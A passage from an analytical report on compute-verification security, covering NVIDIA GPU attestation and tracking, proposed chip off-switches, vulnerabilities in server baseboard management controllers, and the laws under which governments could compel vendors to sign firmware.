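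The GPU derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and from what Gu and colleagues call "specific firmware measurements", much as DICE does. But NVIDIA has not fully documented which measurements the GPU uses, so B could not assume that every firmware update would change the key. The factory also burns a separate identity key into each GPU, and B would need to know whether anyone had kept a copy.

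NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the reference-value service lists six kinds of measured component, including firmware, hardware configuration and the GPU's changing state while it runs. NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, so a malicious version built in the usual way would automatically get matching values.

To keep its own list, B would have to know exactly what each measurement covers. A customer who had worked through the process asked about this on NVIDIA's developer forum, under the title *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

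NVIDIA recommends the cloud route, as the title of its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows. This suits a company worried about intruders on its own servers, who cannot easily alter a verdict issued elsewhere. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS, the service also runs in a protected environment that is itself attested. For B, though, this is the worst available route, because NVIDIA could issue a false pass for one GPU without changing any firmware, and B would have no measurements of its own to contradict it.

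### Working without NVIDIA's services

A local verifier solves only part of this problem. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can use one instead of the NRAS verdict, but Intel says the service still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

On an air-gapped network those requests fail. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists errors for failed downloads of reference files and for requests that time out. B could get around the first problem by downloading the files elsewhere and carrying them in, since NVIDIA's signature would reveal any changes. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, gives the command for listing the files, which cover GPUs and some network cards and switches.

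Saved certificate statuses are harder to rely on, because NVIDIA may have revoked a certificate since its status was saved. B could change the open-source verifier to accept old statuses, but it might then trust a GPU whose key had leaked.

Sanctions could have a similar effect even on a user with an internet connection. NVIDIA announced that the three services would require an access key, linked to an NVIDIA account, from 15 August 2025. If NVIDIA refused or cancelled the account, the user would lose current revocation information and the reference values for new releases. Customers or software that required a fresh verdict from NVIDIA would reject the machine. The GPU itself should continue to work, since none of the five steps requires permission from NVIDIA's servers to run computations.

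NVIDIA's attestation services also collect the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, according to the company's privacy notice. An IP address often indicates a country, so the services alone could give NVIDIA a rough record of where many of its GPUs are.

### How Fleet Intelligence reports location and status

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, which it now offers free as Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program, called an agent, on the server that contains the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent receives GPU readings through the driver and NVIDIA's existing monitoring software. It also collects information about the server's processor, memory, disks and network. The GPU's own firmware supplies readings and signed attestation reports.

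According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent by default sends health data every minute and runs attestation every 24 hours. NVIDIA's cloud service checks the attestation report and records a pass or fail. NVIDIA supports this check on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only the monitoring on Hopper.

The service can indicate location in two ways. The simpler one is a label that the customer enters. NVIDIA's *Inventory* tells customers to give each machine a "compute zone" when they enrol it, and the service groups machines by zone. These labels help an honest company organise its equipment, but a smuggler could enter a false one.

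The second method uses the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official described it to Reuters, whose report appears as The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The official said its accuracy would match that of other internet-based location services. In general, if a server sends a challenge and receives the GPU's signed answer after time *t*, the distance *d* between them has an upper limit:

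*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. An answer after 10 milliseconds means the GPU is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The operator can make the GPU seem further away by adding delay, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. But the limit applies to whatever device holds the signing key. If NVIDIA had certified a key in an imitation GPU, the delay would give the maximum distance to the imitation.

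Customers have considerable control over the agent. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, and NVIDIA's *Usage* gives commands for stopping it, ending its enrolment with the cloud service, and saving its data to local files instead of sending them. Customers can also turn off attestation alone. But they cannot inspect the GPU firmware that supplies the readings, and removing the agent leaves that firmware and its identity key in place.

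NVIDIA told Reuters that the service cannot send commands back to registered machines and that "there is no kill switch" in its GPUs. An outside programmer can test much of the first claim by reading the agent's code. The kill-switch claim is harder to test because most of the relevant firmware is closed, although nothing in the public record contradicts it. Like Intel's denial of back doors, NVIDIA's statement does not rule out a future firmware update that adds a kill switch.

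### Proposals for usage limits and an off-switch

Several researchers have proposed adding controls of this kind openly. The mildest proposals only check location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggesting that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The institute estimated that the work could take as little as six months and would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary rented servers, which might reduce the cost.

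Other proposals would limit how much work a chip can do. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, according to a RAND study that Ansari discusses. RAND suggests adding logic that compares these counts with a maximum set by a licence. Ansari thinks this would be the cheapest form of metering to build but the weakest against a hostile owner, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. He rates on-chip metering as needing further research and cites another study that found no working prototypes. He also quotes an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread use another four years.

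These estimates are for a control that must withstand an owner who knows about it and wants to defeat it. A secret off-switch could be much simpler, because the owner would not know to attack it. The lack of a working meter is therefore weak evidence that NVIDIA could not disable a GPU through a firmware update, and no evidence that NVIDIA has prepared such an update.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls his earlier firmware-based design the fastest way to deploy an off-switch backed by a chip's hardware. It would use security features that chips already have, but he warns that a skilled physical attack on a single point might defeat it. His newer design would instead place thousands of small "security blocks" in future chips. Each block works as follows:

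1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip turns on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that controls the licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits.
4. A valid licence increases the allowance, and each operation reduces it by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

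The chip needs regular permission, so an owner cannot escape the control by taking it offline. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

Infobae reports that US congressman Bill Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act, which he already supports, would only provide for locating chips.

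If a licence check were in firmware, NVIDIA could change it with an ordinary signed update. With a check built into circuits, as in Petrie's blocks, NVIDIA could not change the key or the checking circuits after manufacture, and B's inspectors could look for both under a microscope. Whoever held the licence key could still stop B's chips by refusing to sign licences.

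## Baseboard management controllers in AI servers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that lets operators control the server remotely, even when its main processor is off. One of its ordinary functions is turning off the server's power, so someone with access to it could stop B's accelerators more simply than with a licence check or a hidden trigger in the GPU. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no kill switch, but the BMC can shut them down without one. Remote power control is a disclosed feature, and it becomes a backdoor only if someone other than the operator secretly keeps access to it.

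### What the controller can reach

A BMC has its own processor, firmware and network address. GIGABYTE's specification for the G894-SD3-AAX7, a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, lists two network ports used only for management and a separate 12-volt standby output on the power supplies. Standby power keeps a BMC running while the rest of the server is off, and according to runZero, a network-security company, the BMC also stays reachable over the network.

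A BMC can restart the server, open a remote console, attach a virtual disk and replace firmware, as Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) explains. With a virtual disk, a remote operator can boot the server into an operating system of their choice.

Administrators can update GPU firmware through the BMC. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes a server with one tray for the main processors and the BMC, and another for the GPUs, the switches that link them, and a second controller called the HMC (HGX Management Controller). An administrator with the BMC's address and a password can update firmware on both trays over the network, without using the server's operating system. Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware* describes a system where the administrator sends the HMC's update to the BMC's address, and the update automatically includes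 new firmware for the processor and GPUs.

The GPU still checks NVIDIA's signature on firmware delivered through the BMC, so a hostile BMC could deliver GPU firmware that NVIDIA had signed but could not make the GPU accept an unsigned file. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page also says that an update to the H100 GPU board through Dell's BMC may fail if the server is off, because the BMC does not list the board then.

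AI data centres also use BMCs to monitor GPU temperatures and power consumption, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NVIDIA lists finer energy readings for processors and GPUs among the improvements to its H100 servers' BMC firmware.

### Several companies in one server

GIGABYTE's B300 server shows how many companies may be able to change the code on a single machine.

| Part | Company | Home country |
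|---|---|---|
| BMC chip (AST2600) | ASPEED | Taiwan |
| BMC firmware base (probably MegaRAC SP-X) | AMI | United States |
| Complete server and its firmware releases | GIGABYTE | Taiwan |
| GPU board and its HMC | NVIDIA | United States |
| Main processors | Intel | United States |

The firmware base is the least certain entry because GIGABYTE's specification does not name it. The reseller Source Code lists AMI's MegaRAC SP-X for a GIGABYTE server with the same BMC chip and very similar hardware. However, GIGABYTE's server subsidiary, Giga Computing, has a guide to BMC firmware made by Insyde, a Taiwanese company. B would therefore have to check each model.

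Public specifications do not show who holds each signing key. The company that releases a firmware file usually signs it, so GIGABYTE probably signs the BMC firmware and NVIDIA the HMC firmware. NVIDIA issues separate signed packages for the two controllers in its own GB200 systems.

If A is the United States, B also has to consider Taiwan's government, which could pressure a company that signs BMC firmware. Thieves could also steal the company's signing key, as they did at MSI. A would have reason to worry too if it used the same servers.

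### The AMI flaw

In March 2025, the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that lets an attacker gain full administrative access to the BMC without a password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* reports that AMI rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum CVSS severity score.

On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for US federal agencies to fix the problem or stop using the product.

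Eclypsium says an attacker with this access could alter the BIOS or the BMC's own firmware, make the server restart endlessly, or damage it permanently by raising its voltage. The company sells protection against such attacks, but most of the actions it describes follow from what BMCs are designed to do.

There is no sign that AMI planted the vulnerability, but it is still good evidence about the channel, because an attacker can turn off a server or restart it repeatedly without a signing key. B could be exposed even if it knew exactly who held every key. The flaw was in a firmware base that AMI supplies to many server makers, so a mistake by a company that B had never dealt with could affect servers of several brands.

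### Three attempts to repair Supermicro's check

In January 2025, Supermicro, an American server maker, fixed a flaw in its BMC firmware's signature check that could let an attacker install altered firmware. That September, Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that Binarly had found a way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198).

The BMC used a table inside the uploaded file to decide which parts of the file the signature had to cover. An attacker could supply a table that made the BMC accept a genuine Supermicro signature even though it did not cover the code the BMC would run.

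The Hacker News (2025) gives the two flaws medium scores of 6.6 and 6.4, while Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* rates CVE-2025-6198 at 7.2 (high). An attacker needs administrator access or must trick an administrator into installing the file. As of September 2025, CISA had recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2025-6198, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025).

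Binarly then got around both of the new fixes. Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) concluded that these solved the problem, with two reservations: Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, and on one of the two boards he studied, the new check ran inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already controlled the BMC might bypass it.

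The Supermicro flaws endanger the verifier more than the AMI flaw does. Like AMD's EntrySign flaw, they help B's operators, who could install BMC firmware on an unpatched machine that would report false readings. If A's inspectors had relied on Supermicro's signature to guarantee the BMC's firmware, they would have been wrong for at least a year.

### More flaws in 2026

In April 2026 Cisco fixed a flaw in its BMC that let an attacker without a password change the administrator's password. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* gives the flaw a score of 9.8. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reported no attacks using it.

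In July the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet. About two-thirds of them gave out data that an attacker could use to guess a password offline, because of a weakness researchers described in 2013. At an American company that rents out GPU servers, Lava recovered the passwords of two machines with current Supermicro boards. Lava told the company the same day, and the company fixed the problem.

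HD Moore, a co-founder of runZero, presented the largest set of findings in August. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, it covered 123 vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors, many of them unpatched. Moore estimated that an attacker could easily break into about a third of the BMCs on companies' internal networks, up from 12 per cent before his research. Some of the exposed machines held a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware. Products from the Chinese maker H3C are also affected, so replacing American BMCs with Chinese ones would change who signs the firmware but not necessarily make it more secure.

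Most of the flaws Moore found in BMCs were ordinary mistakes, although he calls BMCs "effectively a sanctioned backdoor". One was closer to a backdoor: Supermicro had added a fixed password to stop its BMCs leaking password data, and that password became a way in. Supermicro apparently meant it as a protection, which makes it a vulnerability rather than a backdoor.

### Does the BMC matter less than the GPU?

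The BMC is arguably a minor concern when determining which program a GPU is running. It sits outside the computation and does not hold the key that the GPU uses to sign attestation reports.

But the separation between the BMC and the GPU board is imperfect. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned of a flaw that let a BMC administrator become an administrator of the HMC on NVIDIA's Hopper boards, with a severity score of 8.1. In September, CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) described the same kind of flaw on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, with a score of 6.7. NVIDIA has released fixes for both, but the fact that the flaw recurred suggests that inspectors should not assume the GPU board is safe from a hostile BMC.

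The argument also leaves out how much a verification scheme depends on things other than the computation. Suppose the two states install a verification chip in each server. The chip checks the signature on its own firmware, holds its own secret key and signs reports about the GPUs' use.

| What a hostile BMC tries | What happens | Does the chip's check of its own firmware prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
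| Replace the chip's firmware | The chip rejects an unsigned file | Yes, unless the attacker can obtain a valid signature |
| Forge a report | The BMC does not have the chip's key | Yes, as long as the key stays inside the chip |
| Install a different signed BIOS or GPU firmware | The server no longer runs the inspected version | No, but the next attestation report should show the change |
| Restart the server or cut its power | Work stops, and reports may be missing | No |
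| Supply false sensor readings | The chip signs false numbers | No |

False readings are the most serious of these problems if the verifier uses energy to estimate computation. In simplified form:

*C* = *E* × *η*

*C* is the number of operations, *E* is the energy used and *η* is the number of operations per unit of energy. If the BMC reports half the true *E*, the estimate of *C* also halves. For example, 1,000 servers that each draw 12 kilowatts use 8.64 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. If every BMC reports 6 kilowatts, the verifier receives a total of only 4.32 gigawatt-hours, and half of the training goes unrecorded. The verification chip's signature would still be valid on every report, because the chip cannot detect that the number it received is wrong. A separate meter on the building's power supply would reveal the difference.

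Restarts clear microcode patches from the processor, which could remove evidence that an inspector needs. They could also make an honest state look guilty. If A's government used a hostile BMC update to interrupt reports from B's data centre, A could then accuse B of hiding something, and B would struggle to prove that it had not turned the machines off itself.

The GPU's firmware matters more than the BMC for establishing what a chip computed, but the BMC matters at least as much for keeping the chip running and for any measurement that passes through it. A good design would give the verification chip its own sensors and treat everything from the BMC as unconfirmed.

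### A separate management network

The usual advice is to keep BMCs on a separate network, as the Dutch national cybersecurity centre recommended after the Cisco flaw. GIGABYTE's dedicated management ports make this possible. A separate network would have kept Lava's searches from finding those 36,872 machines, and B should certainly have one.

But mistakes can defeat the separation. On many servers the BMC shares a network port with the main system, and Moore says that after a configuration error the BMC may join whatever network that port is connected to. An attacker who controls the server's operating system may also be able to reach the BMC through a local channel that needs no separate password. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (July 2026) described a flaw in cloud-management software that let users with permission to set up a server send commands to its BMC.

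A separate network also does not help against a signed update that B's own staff install, such as one that turns off the server on a set date.

### OpenBMC with the owner's keys

OpenBMC is an open-source firmware project that Google, Intel, NVIDIA and Supermicro use in some of their products. B's engineers could read the source code, compile it and sign the result with B's own key, if the board accepts an owner's key. On the GIGABYTE server, this would remove AMI's code and GIGABYTE's power to sign BMC firmware, but NVIDIA could still sign firmware for the GPU board.

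Open code can still contain serious mistakes. Moore found that an attacker could log in to OpenBMC as any user, and Network World notes that such a flaw affects every product built on the shared code. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical OpenBMC flaws on 15 September. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes another, with a score of 6.5, that let users with read-only access make themselves administrators. But B could repair such flaws itself without waiting for a vendor.

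Owner-controlled keys make matters worse for the verifier, though. If A controls the signing key for the BMCs in its own data centre, A can install firmware that misreports power use, and the BMCs will accept it as genuine. B would have to insist on approving A's firmware or ignore the BMCs' readings.

### A root of trust that checks the BMC

A server can also have a separate root-of-trust chip that checks the BMC's firmware before the BMC starts. This is a strong defence against an attacker who has broken into the BMC and wants to leave altered firmware behind, but it depends on the code that decides what the signature covers. Ivanov recommends turning on root-of-trust protection where the hardware supports it, though Binarly's second bypass of Supermicro's check worked whether or not the protection was on.

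Even a faultless signature check would accept a malicious BMC update if the authorized company had signed it. The root-of-trust chip that protects the BMC may also need updates. NVIDIA's guide for the DGX B200 includes instructions for updating that chip's firmware, so B would have to trust NVIDIA's signature on both that firmware and the BMC's.

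## Whether a government can make a chip vendor sign

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD hold the signing keys for their own firmware, and nobody has shown that the US government has copies. To put validly signed hostile code into state B's data centre, state A has to order the company to help, persuade it, or get the key another way. The argument's third premise is that A can do at least one of these.

Governments ask technology companies for several kinds of help, and the law treats them differently:

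- **Hand over data.** The company copies records it already has, such as which serial numbers it sold to which customer.
- **Disclose a flaw.** The company tells the government about a security hole, perhaps before there is a fix.
- **Write new code.** The company's engineers build something that does not yet exist.
- **Sign it for a chosen target.** The company uses its key to make one customer's devices accept the code.
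- **Keep silent.** The company may not tell the customer what it has done.

Signing takes the least work and matters most to B. A government with good engineers could write the code itself, but it could not make the chips accept that code without the signing key. Data and flaws are also useful, since A could use serial numbers to choose targets and may be able to get in through an unfixed flaw without any signature.

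### The law in four countries

| Country | Hand over data | Disclose a flaw | Write new code | Sign for a chosen target | Keep silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, by subpoena, warrant or surveillance directive (50 U.S.C. § 1881a) | No general duty | Disputed under the All Writs Act (28 U.S.C. § 1651) | Disputed on the same grounds | Often, through sealed orders and secret directives |
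| United Kingdom | Yes, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | No general duty, but section 258A can require notice of planned product changes | Yes, for telecommunications operators (section 253) | Arguably, to carry out a hacking warrant (section 128) | Yes (sections 132 and 255) |
| Australia | Yes, under the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 | Possibly, as "technical information" (Telecommunications Act 1997, section 317E) | Yes, with limits (section 317T) | Possibly, if the weakness is not "systemic" (section 317ZG) | Yes (section 317ZF) |
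| China | Yes (Data Security Law, Article 35) | Yes, within two days (2021 vulnerability rules, Article 7) | Probably, under a general duty to assist (National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14) | Probably, under the same duty | Yes (National Intelligence Law, Article 7) |

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets US federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

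Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act fits the two-state case better, because it covers intelligence about foreigners abroad. It allows the government to direct certain communications providers to give, in secret, any assistance a surveillance operation needs, and a special court can enforce these directives. In 2024 Congress extended it to many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It is unclear whether a chip maker with an update channel has that kind of access. Congress also set section 702 to expire in April 2026, so the power to issue new directives depends on later extensions. US officials told Senator Ron Wyden, in answers that became public in 2017, that the government had not yet asked the court to make a provider alter its encryption.

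A British technical capability notice requires a company to build and maintain the ability to help with future warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption the company applied. A minister issues the notice, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The law covers "telecommunications operators", a broad term that may or may not include a company that only makes chips.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 added the powers in the table to the Telecommunications Act, and it expressly covers makers of components for communications equipment. It forbids the government from making a company build in a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, but the definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into devices connected with a particular person. The ban therefore protects against a backdoor in every chip, but much less against an update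 that works only on B's serial numbers. The Act also forbids demands that would endanger other people's information, though firmware locked to one data centre might satisfy that rule too.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep its secrets. The law does not mention signing keys, but it also has nothing like Australia's bar on systemic weaknesses. The 2021 rules require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, and forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the treaty's chips came from a Chinese company, state A would have at least as much reason to worry as state B has about an American one.

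### Apple and one iPhone in 2016

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work phone, an iPhone 5C owned by the county government, which agreed to a search. But the phone was locked with a passcode. It imposed growing delays between guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones.

On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple under the All Writs Act to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. The FBI wanted to bypass the phone's erase function, enter passcode guesses electronically and remove the delays that the software added between guesses. The order suggested that Apple provide a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and contain the phone's unique identifier, so that it would load only on that phone. Apple could do the work on its own premises and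 give the FBI remote access.

In the notation for single-device signing, the government wanted Apple to sign Hash(*d*, *F*), where *d* was the identifier of one phone and *F* was software that nobody had written yet. The order did not require Apple to keep it secret, and Apple published its refusal the same day.

In its formal objection on 25 February, Apple made several arguments:

- Congress had considered the duties of technology companies and had not given courts this power. A 1994 wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, even limited the government's ability to dictate designs.
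- The work would take six to ten employees between two and four weeks, and Apple would then have to protect the result from thieves.
- Other prosecutors and foreign governments would ask for the same thing.
- Computer code is speech, so forcing Apple to write and sign it would violate the First Amendment. Conscripting the company in this way would also deny it due process under the Fifth.

The government answered that it wanted access to one phone and that Apple could destroy the software afterwards. Both sides were partly right about reuse. The identifier would have kept the signed file from working on other phones, but Apple could have changed the identifier and signed again in minutes. Most of the work would have gone into the first request, and Apple used its estimate of that work as part of its defence. Apple would have found it harder to resist each later request on grounds of burden.

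In a footnote to its March reply, the government raised the possibility of Apple handing over its source code and signing key instead, which would save Apple's programmers some work. It had not asked for them because it thought Apple would like that even less. It cited Lavabit, a small email company that was ordered to hand over its encryption keys in 2013. A federal appeals court upheld penalties against Lavabit in 2014, mainly because the company had not raised its objections properly in the lower court. With Apple's code and key, the FBI could have signed software for any iPhone of that kind without asking Apple again.

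On 29 February, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, refused a similar request in a drug case. The phone in that case ran older software, so Apple could extract its data without writing new code, as it had done for investigators many times before. Orenstein still held that the All Writs Act did not give him the power to compel Apple's help, because Congress had considered such duties and not imposed them. He added that even if he had the power, he would have refused after weighing the burden on Apple and the government's need.

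The two orders conflicted, and no higher court settled the matter. The day before a hearing in California on 22 March, the government said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it said the method had worked and withdrew its demand. In April it dropped its appeal in New York after someone provided the passcode for the phone in that case. A 2018 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit had not asked its outside contractors for help until shortly before the government went to court, and that one contractor was already close to a solution.

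Apple's resistance is good evidence that a large vendor may fight a demand to sign. But Apple was fighting in public, over a phone that the FBI already had and whose owner had agreed to the search. An All Writs Act order also needs an existing case to support, and a US court would be an unusual place to seek a warrant against a foreign government's data centre. A would be more likely to use intelligence law, and B might never hear of the dispute.

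### Britain's notice to Apple

*The Washington Post* reported on 7 February 2025 that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice in January. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that only the user has the keys. The newspaper said Britain wanted to be able to read the protected data of users anywhere in the world.

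Apple withdrew the feature in Britain on 21 February instead of building a way around it, and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April and confirmed that Apple had brought a claim. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But on 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the government had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. British law stops Apple from revealing a notice without permission, so it is hard for outsiders to confirm later developments.

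Unlike the American demand, the British one asked for a lasting capability, came from a minister, and was secret from the start, and these differences matter for B. Without the leak, British users might have seen a privacy feature disappear and never known why. Apple could respond by withdrawing an optional feature, but NVIDIA could not easily withdraw a GPU's start-up firmware. US pressure also seems to have helped Apple. If A were the United States and the vendor were American, the vendor's most powerful potential ally would be the government making the demand.

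### The Chip Security Act

A government can also control what a company may sell. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export advanced AI chips and attach conditions to it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) does not count new licence conditions as a mandate on exporters, because exporters have no presumption of approval. In practice a chip maker can refuse such a condition only by giving up the sale. In August 2025 NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences.

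The Chip Security Act would use this power to fight smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act by November, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

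On 4 December, Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had cleared it for the final defence bill with "minimal changes". Congress had not yet passed that bill or released its final text. The table compares the original *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) with the House version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposed addition, dated 28 June, to the defence bill.

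| Point | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A way to check for illegal diversion, such as audits, signed statements from a trusted company, or timed signals between chip and server |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
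| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work | The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch |

Under the June wording on kill switches, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, but this is not a ban. The same list leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. Commerce would still have to study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

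Under this text, the Act would locate chips or account for them, but it would not itself disable any. An exporter might comply through audits, without changing firmware. If Commerce chose timed signals, the vendor might have to write and sign new code, but it would do so openly. Customers might still receive different signed firmware, because Huizenga would let Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and parties. B could then have an official reason for receiving firmware that other customers do not get, so it would learn less by comparing its files with theirs.

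The June version covers data-centre GPUs and similar products but leaves out ordinary main processors and network switches. It would therefore not apply to Intel's management engine.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could use a mandatory mechanism to find chips or even disable them. Its argument about disabling chips rests partly on a study that the original bill required but the June version dropped. The concern is still fair for any firmware mechanism, but it hardly applies to audits.

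Others think the Act is too weak. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version makes inspections only one of about four options. It calls them "periodic" but does not say they must be random, so a company could move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrive. Stronger mechanisms might take about four years. Rehman also wants the Act to require Commerce to record where every exported chip is, since those records could later help verify a treaty. The June version makes the record optional too. Such a record would also give A a list of targets, which is a drawback for B.

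### Foster's licences and NVIDIA's new condition

In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, planned rules that would track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, kept only the tracking. His planned 2027 bill would bring back the licence check.

No published text shows how the check would work. If the check were in firmware, US law would for the first time clearly require a chip vendor to sign code that can stop a customer's chip. Because this kill switch would be disclosed, B could take it into account before buying, but the vendor could still add a hidden trigger in a later update.

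NVIDIA has already made tracking compulsory for some customers without a law requiring it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its GPU-monitoring service. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* says the purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, enforces export controls.

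Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report of a narrower rule for cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status. The new condition covers more companies, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the condition or what the penalties are. Fleet Intelligence runs mainly as a program on the server, so the announcement does not show that NVIDIA has signed any new GPU firmware. The announcement also does not cover a government data centre that rents nothing out.

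The episode does show how far a vendor may go before a law compels it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Yet according to Infobae, Foster says NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. By the end of November NVIDIA was itself imposing a form of tracking, while Congress was examining its export compliance.

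### Reasons to refuse, and ways around a refusal

A vendor facing a demand to sign hostile code has good reasons to fight it. The law is uncertain in the United States, and companies can challenge orders in all three democracies in the table. NVIDIA also took a public position in August 2025, when it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports. A hostile update would make that statement false and give every foreign customer a reason to leave.

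Transformer notes that even open tracking might push foreign buyers towards Huawei and other competitors. This pressure is weaker where the vendor has few sales left to lose. NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. If B were China, NVIDIA's main commercial worry would be losing customers elsewhere.

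Exposure is a further risk, and it grows with the number of people involved. Suppose *n* people know about a hostile update and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret for *t* years is then 0.99^(*n* × *t*). The secret has a 37 per cent chance of lasting five years if 20 people know it, and an 86 per cent chance if three do. The 1 per cent rate is only illustrative, but the comparison shows why a government would prefer to involve only a few people with access to the signing system.

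Secrecy orders add to this advantage by threatening anyone who talks. In Australia, unauthorised disclosure can lead to five years in prison.

A government may not need an order to get a vendor's cooperation. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a particular random-number generator the default in one of its products. Researchers had already warned that whoever chose the generator's constants might be able to predict its output. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. If that is true, a vendor can cooperate with an agency without understanding what it has agreed to.

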